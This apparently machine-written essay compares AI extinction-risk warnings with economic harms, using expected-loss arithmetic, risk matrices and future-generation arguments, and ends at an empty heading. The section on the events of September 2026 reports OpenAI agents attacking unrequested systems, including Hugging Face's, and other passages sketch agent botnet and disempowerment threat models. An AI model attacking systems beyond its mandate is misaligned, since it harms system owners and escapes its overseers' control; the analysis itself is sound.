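# Catastrophic scenarios and economic harms in the public debate over AI risk

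## The complaint and the premises it rests on

The public debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is partly about which harms to worry about first. Some researchers and company leaders warn of catastrophe, in which AI systems more capable than people escape human control and, at worst, everyone dies. Others point to economic harms, meaning job loss, lower wages, greater inequality and the concentration of economic power. Economic power is concentrated when a few firms or people control markets, capital and income, and gain political influence as a result. Critics often complain that catastrophe takes up too much of the debate and draws attention away from jobs and power. They describe human extinction as dramatic but improbable and the economic harms as nearly certain, though each part of that description is open to challenge.

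### The events of September 2026

The complaint found a large new audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and posted a warning on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. VandeHei and Allen (2026) gathered the three posts the next morning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. They thought it reckless to ignore such people but conceded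 that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise."

Four days later, on Saturday, September 12, heads of the largest AI companies joined in. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing for slower development at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and that Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now has its own AI division, endorsed it an hour later, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

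The executives endorsed something narrower than a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies continue training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up, with outside evaluators working inside each company to check. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

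Critics answered within days, and several used the word "distraction" or a similar one. On September 11, Albergotti (2026) argued in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe AI could kill everyone will miss real risks such as economic or societal destabilisation. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives privately believed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asked why the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public should help police it.

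### The extinction statement of 2023

The same quarrel had broken out in 2023. As Lennard recalls, hundreds of researchers, company heads, investors and academics signed a one-sentence open letter that year declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial in response, headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that talk of AI destroying humanity served the technology companies and hindered regulation of harms already under way. This argument makes up most of the 2026 complaint.

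The warnings go back further still. Ball's October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking's repeated prophecies. Amodei has some sympathy with critics of the warnings made in 2023 and 2024. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in those years, with language that recalled religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable.

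So the complaint took shape before the present systems existed, which affects how much its age should count. In the September essay, Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Someone who dismissed talk of extinction then could point to how weak the models were. In late 2026 that person has to look at the evidence again, and so does anyone who found the warnings persuasive then and has simply repeated them since.

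### Probability, magnitude and risk

Much of the dispute depends on words that both sides use loosely. Probability is how likely an event is, expressed as a number from 0 to 100%. Insurers estimate the probability of car accidents or house fires by counting past cases. There are no past cases of human extinction to count, so a figure such as Hubinger's expresses a degree of belief, and a reader may fairly ask what it is based on. Magnitude is the size of the harm if the event happens, measured in deaths, dollars, jobs or whatever else people care about.

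Risk brings the two together. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies a standard formula to this dispute:

R = H × E × V

Here H is the probability of a hazard, E (the exposure) is the value of what the hazard could damage, and V (the vulnerability) is the share of that value it would destroy. Suppose a river has a 1% chance each year of flooding a street of houses worth $50 million, and a flood would destroy a fifth of their value. The risk is 0.01 × $50 million × 0.2, or $100,000 a year. For extinction, the exposure is every human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. Benthall objects that this E is gigantic while H is very poorly specified, since "AI" is a vague name for a hazard, and that the far likelier exposures are more mundane.

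A catastrophic risk is the chance of a harm above some stated threshold. Authors set different thresholds, so a percentage means very little without its threshold. Amodei, for example, fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe by many definitions, even though humanity would survive it.

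Existential risk is narrower, meaning the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Benthall wonders what Marks could have meant by outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction. The usual answer is this loss of control, in which everyone might still be alive but have no say in how the world runs. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a 2024 survey that asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

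This second half also makes it harder to separate economic harms from catastrophic ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an existential catastrophe without a robot uprising. It argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they could not run without human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI does that work more cheaply, firms and governments have less reason to keep people content, and firms that profit from the change can spend their growing wealth on politics and public opinion to push it further. On this account, job loss is an early stage of the catastrophe, so a critic who says "worry about jobs, not extinction" is treating two stages of one process as separate problems.

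### The argument in four premises

No one critic sets the complaint out step by step. Put together from the various columns and interviews, it runs as follows:

1. An AI catastrophe is unlikely.
2. Economic harms from AI are nearly certain.
3. Attention to catastrophe reduces attention to economic harms.
4. Likelier harms deserve priority, or at least more attention than they now get.

Therefore the public debate overemphasises catastrophe.

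**Catastrophe is unlikely.** The evidence is indirect and consists of surveys of AI researchers, forecasts by people with good track records, incidents and tests involving current systems, and arguments about how a disaster would unfold. The claims also cover different periods. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replies to the claim that AI could cause human extinction by 2030. Hubinger's 10% estimate covers the decade to 2036, so a person could agree with both.

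Amodei saw the OpenAI incident as a rehearsal for something much worse, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributed it to poor security. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) reports her view that the engineers had switched off the usual safeguards, accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and could have shut it down at any time had they been watching. Security experts interviewed for Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argue that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. These readings are partly compatible, because careless engineers are a reason to expect accidents, and the severity of the next one depends on what the model can do by then.

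**Economic harms are nearly certain.** The evidence on this premise comes from labour statistics, company accounts and economists' forecasts, and covers who has lost work, what has happened to pay and how much income goes to the largest firms. It is hard to show that AI caused a change that interest rates or an ordinary downturn might also explain. The premise also depends on which harm is meant. Ball's examples of real and present dangers are fraud, child sexual abuse images, breach of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy. Lennard's are data centres and AI in war. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) describes an American special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a nuclear cargo aboard a Chinese ship, and military planes took off before officials caught the mistake. Strong evidence for these present harms does not show that AI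 will destroy jobs on a large scale, so the economic version of the complaint needs separate evidence.

**Attention to catastrophe reduces attention to economic harms.** This is usually called crowding out, and it can also apply to money and law-making. Counting articles about extinction cannot establish this causal claim, because nobody knows what the same newspapers would have printed instead. Better evidence comes from experiments that ask people about everyday harms after only some of them have read about catastrophe. Bills, budgets and research grants can show whether one subject shrinks as the other grows. The premise treats attention as fixed, which may be wrong. Berkowitz reports that in the week of the warnings, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session and do something about AI. Interest in AI as a whole had grown, and some of it could extend to jobs.

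Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns is also a separate question from why companies engage in it. Alexander rejects as plainly false the theory that they do so to distract people from more immediate harms. Even if Alexander is right, the talk could still distract people, and Ball cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe on the possibility of an unintended smokescreen.

**Likelier harms deserve priority.** This premise is a principle about how to choose, so measurement cannot settle it. It is the only premise that connects the facts to the conclusion, because the claims that catastrophe is unlikely and economic harm nearly certain are about probability and leave out magnitude. As a general rule, it looks doubtful. A household is far likelier to break a plate than to lose its home to fire, but it buys insurance against the fire. The weaker claim that likelier harms deserve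 more attention than they now get is easier to defend, because it requires showing only that jobs get too small a share of attention, without ranking them above extinction.

### A strong and a moderate version

People who call extinction talk a distraction mean different things by it. The strong version of the complaint is that the talk is baseless, so nearly any amount of it is too much. Marcus calls the scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), calls the claims overblown. Marcus argues that machines are not now trying to take over the world, and that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to would need a way to kill every last person, which he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication. He accepts that many people at the AI companies sincerely believe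 in the danger, and he expects superintelligence to arrive eventually.

It is harder to tell which premise Ball's version rests on. He writes that Hubinger's number "seems plucked out of thin air", which is fair, since Hubinger's post gives no derivation. But a badly supported estimate of 10% is not evidence that the true figure is 0.1%. It leaves the probability unknown, which is a weaker position than the premise that catastrophe is unlikely. In the October essay, Ball says the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not the numbers. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and journalists have let it.

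Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes the moderate version of the complaint. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he said in an interview of November 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He objects that existential risk is "stealing all the attention" from a thousand other things that are already going to happen. His first example is jobs, where he wants policies that encourage firms to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them. He says that if the panic settles on the idea that AI will kill everyone, people will be unable to talk about anything else.

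Different evidence would refute the two versions. A convincing argument that the chance of extinction is 10% would refute the strong version but barely affect Mollick's, because he already agrees that people should worry. Evidence that talk of extinction takes nothing away from talk of jobs would refute his. Mollick also treats less as certain. He says that there is "going to be an effect of AI on jobs", but in the same interview he says that jobs tend to evolve, that not everything is happening immediately, and that most chief executives he talks to do not want pure automation. He is forecasting change that policy can still steer, which is well short of near-certain mass unemployment, so a critic who makes that larger claim needs other evidence for it.

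## Ranking risks by probability and magnitude

The claim that likelier harms deserve priority needs a rule for weighing how likely a harm is against how large it is. The usual rule is to compare expected losses. An expected loss is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the size of its harm, summed over the outcomes:

Expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + … + (pₙ × Lₙ)

Each p is the probability of an outcome, and each L is the loss if it happens. Suppose a firm is changing its payroll software. There is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong, an 8% chance of a fault that costs $1 million, and a 2% chance of one that costs $20 million. The expected loss is $0 plus $80,000 plus $400,000, or $480,000, and most of it comes from the least likely outcome.

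A harm that is certain has a probability of 1, so a sure loss of $10,000 has an expected loss of $10,000. That is half the expected loss from a 2% chance of losing $1 million. Someone who proved that AI will destroy jobs would have established the probability but would still have to estimate the size of the loss.

The best-known official guideline on the subject is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Under its definitions a likelihood can be subjective and a consequence can be certain, so it covers both an expert's guess about extinction and a sure loss of jobs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's advice as ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact, or expected loss, and allocating effort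 in proportion. Allocating effort this way is often a mistake, because some large risks are very hard to reduce.

### An illustrative comparison

The illustrative comparison below weighs lost jobs against mass death in the rapid-progress scenario, in which AI by 2030 matches or beats the best humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The forecasts come from published surveys, but the prices are rough and other prices would be reasonable.

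Economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost US jobs by 2050 in that scenario. At $200,000 lost per job, the total is $2 trillion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If Americans died at the same rate, about 34 million would die.

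To put a price on those deaths, US officials would use the value of a statistical life. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million. It is based on what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, not on what any particular person is worth. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that economists can ask people about this directly or watch what they do. For example, they can look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work.

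At $14.2 million each, 34 million deaths come to about $483 trillion. The break-even probability, at which the two harms have the same expected loss, is then:

$2 trillion ÷ $483 trillion = 0.41%

Catastrophe is the larger risk if its probability is above about 0.4%. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the probability at 5% by 2050 in the rapid-progress scenario, which gives an expected loss of about $24 trillion, twelve times the loss from lost jobs.

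Both figures depend on AI advancing very fast, which the economists gave a 14% chance on average. Multiplying both losses by 14% does not change their ranking. The 10 million lost jobs are what economists expect if that scenario occurs.

A break-even figure helps most when nobody trusts the probabilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has put the chance of doom at 10–20%, but also told CNN that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". At these prices, a reader who agrees that the numbers are guesses only has to decide whether the chance is above or below about 1 in 240, rather than choose between 5% and 20%.

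### What reverses the order

The figure of $200,000 per job is easy to dispute because it assumes something like a layoff in a bad recession. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, followed American workers through Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. These totals cover 20 years and give later losses less weight. For someone who earned $70,000 a year, the losses come to $98,000 and $196,000.

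Losses of that size over 20 years imply that most of the men went back to work. The economists' forecast is worse because it is about people who leave the labour force. Losing $70,000 a year for 20 years amounts to about $870,000 at the 5% discount rate that Davis and von Wachter use. But some of the 10 million might choose to leave work in a much richer economy and lose very little.

| Loss per job | Total for 10 million jobs | Break-even probability of catastrophe |
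|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1 trillion | 0.21% |
| $200,000 | $2 trillion | 0.41% |
| $870,000 | $8.7 trillion | 1.8% |
| $2.4 million | $24 trillion | 5% |

At the experts' 5%, each lost job would have to cost $2.4 million for the job losses to equal the expected loss from catastrophe. The ranking is more sensitive to the probability of catastrophe. If the experts' estimate is ten times too high and the true figure is 0.5%, the expected loss from catastrophe is $2.4 trillion, about the same as the job losses at $200,000 per job and well below them at $870,000.

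The same experts gave much lower figures for a world of slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant: 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. AI would also displace fewer people in that world, so a fair comparison with job losses has to use the same scenario and period for both. Putting 0.08% into the formula gives about $390 billion, but comparing that with job losses from another scenario would not show that jobs matter more.

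The dollar value assigned to a life can also reverse the ranking. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites a median of about $7 million across US studies, which roughly doubles the break-even probability to 0.84%. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the judge Richard Posner used a value of $50,000 per life when he analyzed the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet, because the risk was so small. At that value, 34 million deaths amount to $1.7 trillion, and even a certain catastrophe would rank below the job losses. *The Black Hole Case* objects that an improbable threat does not make a life less valuable. The objection is sound because the formula already multiplies by the probability, so lowering the value of a life would count the low probability twice.

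A better reason to distrust the $483 trillion is that the $14.2 million comes from risks of around 1 in 10,000, whereas a 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of the population is a 1-in-200 risk for each person. Paying to remove that risk at the official rate would cost every American $71,000. The full $483 trillion is more than 16 times what the country produces in a year. People would run out of money long before they could pay such sums, so the amount they would give up per unit of risk must fall as the risk grows. But the calculation also keeps the figure down by counting only Americans and using the smallest death toll that meets the survey's threshold.

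### A critic's version of the formula

Benthall uses the same method but splits magnitude into exposure and vulnerability, then multiplies both by hazard. In the example, the hazard is 5%, the exposure is 340 million lives at $14.2 million each, and the vulnerability is 10%, which again gives $24 trillion. A critic who uses this formula therefore has to dispute the inputs, as Benthall does.

Benthall's more useful objection is about what counts as the hazard. If AI helps somebody build a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus, and if AI agents set off nuclear weapons, the direct hazard is the weapons. Benthall finds it odd that such stories produce alarm about AI rather than about underinvestment in epidemiology or nuclear disarmament. If a supervirus is possible, somebody may eventually make one without AI, so AI mainly brings the date forward. Stronger public health institutions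 would protect people whoever designed the virus. This is a good argument for reducing vulnerability, though bringing the date forward is itself a harm if the defences are not ready.

The argument is weaker where the AI system itself is trying to dominate people. Unlike a flood, a capable adversary looks for weak points in people's defenses, so a larger hazard could also make people more vulnerable. Benthall treats this as a separate case and wants research on how societies could resist, including whether people could sabotage the supplies of energy and components that such systems need.

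### Ranking risks and ranking actions

To decide where to spend its next dollar, a government needs to know how much harm that dollar would prevent, not just which risk is larger. Suppose, again as an illustration, that $1 billion of safety work would cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, from 5% to 4.999%. That would reduce the expected loss by 0.00001 × $483 trillion, or $4.8 billion. Suppose also that $1 billion spent on helping people stay in work would prevent 1% of the job losses, saving $20 billion. The jobs programme would then save about four times as much per dollar, even though catastrophe is the larger risk by a factor of twelve.

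Both assumptions need checking. Karger and colleagues cite Hyman, Kovak and Leive's study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The assistance raised workers' cumulative earnings by just over $18,000 on average. To gain $20 billion at that rate, the jobs programme would have to help 1.1 million people for about $900 each, which looks very cheap.

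On the other side, Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That averages 0.00025 points per $1 billion, a quarter of the figure in the illustration, although they think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. They calculate that the smaller reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value this at $646 billion, more than the package costs, even with a low value of $7 million per life and heavy discounting because the benefit comes late.

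The weak point is Shulman and Thornley's estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. The estimate may well be right, but nobody has measured the effect. Of the roughly $320 billion in spending they itemise, about $300 billion would go on biological threats and only $10 billion on AI, which is close to what Benthall recommends.

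Spending according to the size of each risk can waste a lot of money. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) simulated budgets that followed simple scores such as probability times impact. In the worst cases, these budgets achieved only 60% of the risk reduction possible for the same cost. Ranking projects by risk reduction per dollar achieved 98–100% of the possible reduction for all but the smallest budgets.

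Economists would ideally divide money so that the last dollar spent on each problem prevents the same expected loss, a rule called equal marginal benefit. The rule works because returns usually fall as the cheap and effective measures run out. If the first $1 billion spent on jobs prevents $20 billion in expected losses but the tenth prevents only $3 billion, the tenth would do more good as the first $1 billion spent on preventing catastrophe, where it would prevent $4.8 billion. Both problems then get money, and it matters much less which one has "priority."

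Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the rule to the choice between preventing extinction and everything else that people buy. In the model, spending should rise until

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction that people give up with the last dollar they do not consume. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in the probability of extinction that this dollar buys, V is the value of the rest of their lives and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Rearranged, the equation gives the share of income, s, that should go on prevention:

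s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

For a rough answer, Jones assumes that 1% more spending on prevention would cut the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so about 1.8% of GDP should go to prevention. The full model, with its own assumptions about how well spending works, gives 15.8%. Jones notes that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, against a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

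In the same model, it is best to spend nothing if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if prevention is five times less effective than Jones assumes. Across 10 million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. The result depends on how likely extinction is and on whether spending can reduce that risk, and there is very little evidence on the second.

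Funders who cannot estimate marginal benefits often use a shorter test of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the size of the problem, tractability is how far extra effort would reduce it, and neglectedness is how little effort it gets already. The three multiply together:

(loss prevented ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in spending) × (percentage increase in spending ÷ extra dollar)

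The middle terms cancel, which leaves loss prevented per extra dollar, the same quantity as before.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) say in *The Economics of p(doom)* that AI safety is neglected, with spending close to zero as a share of the world economy. They calculate that an ideal planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid AI doom, even if its probability were as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates, and they infer that underinvestment is "colossal". But the 10% figure assumes the danger would be removed completely, which no available measure can do. The value of a real safety budget depends on tractability, or how much the spending would reduce the risk, which Jones includes and they do not. Measures against economic harms can be neglected too. In the jobs survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, most of the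 economists supported AI-focused retraining but gave it a 10% chance of happening.

### What the formula leaves out

Expected loss is a total, so it doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed, which is often what worries people about economic harms. In the rapid-progress scenario, the economists expect the US economy in 2050 to be 25% larger than they otherwise forecast, an extra $11 trillion of output a year. An analyst who set that gain against $2 trillion in lost earnings could report no economic harm, though the winners and losers would be different people. The economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by then.

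Those who create a risk may also bear little of it. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers and governments were the most responsible for dealing with them. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore accept more risk than the public would.

Reversibility matters too. A government can compensate a worker or change a bad tax law, but it cannot undo 34 million deaths, and after extinction there would be nobody left to learn from the mistake. When a loss is permanent, waiting for better information has a value that a simple comparison of expected losses omits. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that delaying a powerful technology can be best if its harms are irreversible. Economic harms are not fully reversible either. The Scholars Strategy Network's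 *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* describes a Canadian study which found that children who were 11 to 14 when their fathers lost a job earned 9% less than their peers as young adults.

The basic formula also gives a loss in 2050 the same weight as a loss tomorrow. Analysts usually correct for this by discounting, which means dividing a loss t years away by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the annual discount rate. Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies have used rates of 2%, 3% and 7%. An expected loss of $24 trillion 24 years from now shrinks to about $15 trillion at 2%, $12 trillion at 3% and $5 trillion at 7%. If both harms fall in the same year, discounting shrinks them equally and their order stays the same. Job losses would probably begin earlier, since the economists expect participation in the labour force to drop by 2030, so a high rate strengthens the case for ranking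 them as the bigger problem. Over a century or more, the choice of rate can affect the result more than any other number in the calculation. What the present generation owes to people not yet born is part of the separate dispute over extreme stakes and tiny probabilities.

Ranking risks separately also ignores correlation. Rapid AI progress makes both mass job loss and catastrophe more likely, so the two tend to occur together. This doesn't change the total expected loss, but a government that could manage one of these crises might not manage both at once. Correlation also affects which actions look good. Slower AI development might reduce both harms, but an analyst who works down a list of separate risks would credit it with reducing only one at a time. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that priority lists fail when the effects of different measures are correlated,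 and recommends choosing a portfolio of measures, much as an investor does. With very large disasters, each possible catastrophe is also a background risk that changes how much it is worth paying to avert the others, according to the American Economic Association's summary of work by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck.

Both figures omit harms that have no price. The figure for lost earnings excludes effects on health and schooling. The Scholars Strategy Network reports that after a layoff, people with chronic illnesses see a doctor less often and children are more likely to repeat a grade. The figure for catastrophe counts only deaths. If humanity permanently lost control of its future but everyone survived, the loss would be counted as $0 in the worked example, even though it would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

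### Likelihood and severity on a grid

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of multiplying probability by magnitude. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each risk gets a level on both axes, such as "unlikely" and "severe", and the cell where the two meet sets its priority. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the grid as a screening tool to help decide which issues need attention first. It adds that a single matrix can cover different kinds of loss if people can express them in common terms such as money.

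A risk matrix is quick to fill in and easy to read, but it discards most of the information. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. Very different risks can share a cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. Cox also shows that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the most harmful events are also the rarest. Claims about AI risk tend to show this negative correlation.

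Ranking risks by probability and magnitude can put the smaller harm first. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from Cox in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the top rating for frequency. The small leak is rated negligible in severity and medium in overall risk, while the large one is rated a high risk. Yet the small leak spills 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much as the large one. Critics who say that dramatic events overshadow steady, ordinary harms could fairly cite this case.

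With AI, the opposite error can occur. The research group MIT FutureTech has published the scale that experts used to rate 24 AI risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues. Its top level, "catastrophic", covers financial losses from $100 billion to over $10 trillion, and harms ranging from a million deaths to a threat to humanity's existence. The $2 trillion in lost earnings and the 34 million deaths in the worked example both fall in this level, so an ordinary matrix with this scale would separate them only by likelihood. The job losses, which the example treats as certain within the scenario, would rank above the deaths, which have a 5% chance, even though the expected loss from the deaths is twelve times larger.

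The levels do not match across types of harm either. At $14.2 million per life, a million deaths cost $14.2 trillion, about 140 times the $100 billion that also qualifies as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. However, their experts spread 100 points across the five severity levels for each risk instead of putting it in a single cell, which preserves some of the difference between a likely moderate harm and an unlikely terrible one.

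A risk matrix would mislead less if each step on both axes stood for a tenfold change and the top level did not cover a wide range. Adding a risk's two levels would then rank it roughly as multiplying its probability by its loss would.

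## Whether a small chance of disaster should dominate a ranking

The comparison between 34 million deaths and 10 million lost jobs left out future generations. Some philosophers count everyone who would otherwise have been born, which makes the loss from extinction so large that it outranks unemployment and poverty at almost any probability. If they are right, critics can't establish that an AI catastrophe deserves less attention than jobs just by showing that it is very unlikely.

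### The argument from future generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. In his own view the last 1% mattered far more, because Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and extinction would end human history near its start. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turns this thought into a calculation. Its premises are roughly these:

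1. A human life usually has positive value.
2. Value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
3. A life counts the same whenever it happens, and whether or not the person exists yet.
4. Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ more lives (a billion people at a time, for a billion years, living about 100 years each).
5. Lowering the probability of extinction saves, on average, the same fraction of those lives.

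Cutting the probability by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸, or 100 million, lives. Bostrom also gives an estimate of 10⁵² lives that includes minds running on computers. He says only that one might argue for the most extreme conclusion, that the tiniest cut in risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain. He himself proposes a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

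The first three premises are ethical, and Bostrom assumes them for simplicity without trying to prove them. Many people would reject the claim that a life counts the same whether or not the person exists yet. They think it is good to make people happy but see no value in creating more happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible for the 8 billion people who would die, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. Shulman and Thornley object on political grounds. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on the argument, because it would require the present generation to reduce existential risk even if that meant extreme sacrifices.

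*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) accepts the ethical premises but disputes the arithmetic. Humanity could go extinct in any century, so it would have to survive 10 million centuries in a row to live all of Bostrom's future. If the risk is r per century, the probability of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. For this probability to reach even 1 in 100 million, r has to be below about two in a million. Writers who stress existential risk often put it at 15–20% for this century alone. The "small" reduction therefore requires later generations, whom nobody alive can control, to keep the risk per century about 100,000 times lower than those estimates.

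People today can mostly affect the risk in their own century. In Thorstad's model, the benefit of doing so depends on how long humanity would survive afterwards:

lives gained = lives per century × cut in this century's risk ÷ risk in each later century

The table applies this to Bostrom's figures of a billion lives per century and a 10⁻⁸ reduction in existential risk. In the last row, the limit is the point when Earth stops being habitable.

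| Risk in each later century | Future lives gained |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million |
| None | 100 million |

Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives holds only if the risk soon falls to almost nothing and stays there, an assumption philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis. People who warn that the risk will stay high century after century weaken the argument from future generations, because anyone they save would probably have few descendants.

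The correction can change practical estimates a great deal. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life through a $250 billion programme against biological threats, and one of their models gave $31 to $1,600. Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% per century, counts only the reduction achieved in this century, and gets $60,000 to $3.1 million. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

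Thorstad also doubts that so many people will ever live. Bostrom's figure describes how many people Earth could support, but birth rates in most developed countries have for decades been too low to keep the population steady. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Counting 30 billion future people along with the 8 billion now alive would make extinction about five times as bad as counting only the living, whereas Bostrom's figure makes it more than a million times as bad. Nobody can predict birth rates centuries ahead with much confidence, though, and Thorstad accepts that digital minds might multiply far more easily than humans.

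Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that these corrections don't undermine the case. One possible defence is that nobody knows which row of the table is right. Someone who gives the last row a 1% chance of being right has to count 1% of its 100 million lives, or one million, which is far more than the 50 lives in the first row. But an unlikely theory about the distant future then determines the whole answer, and many people distrust ranking methods that work this way.

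### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

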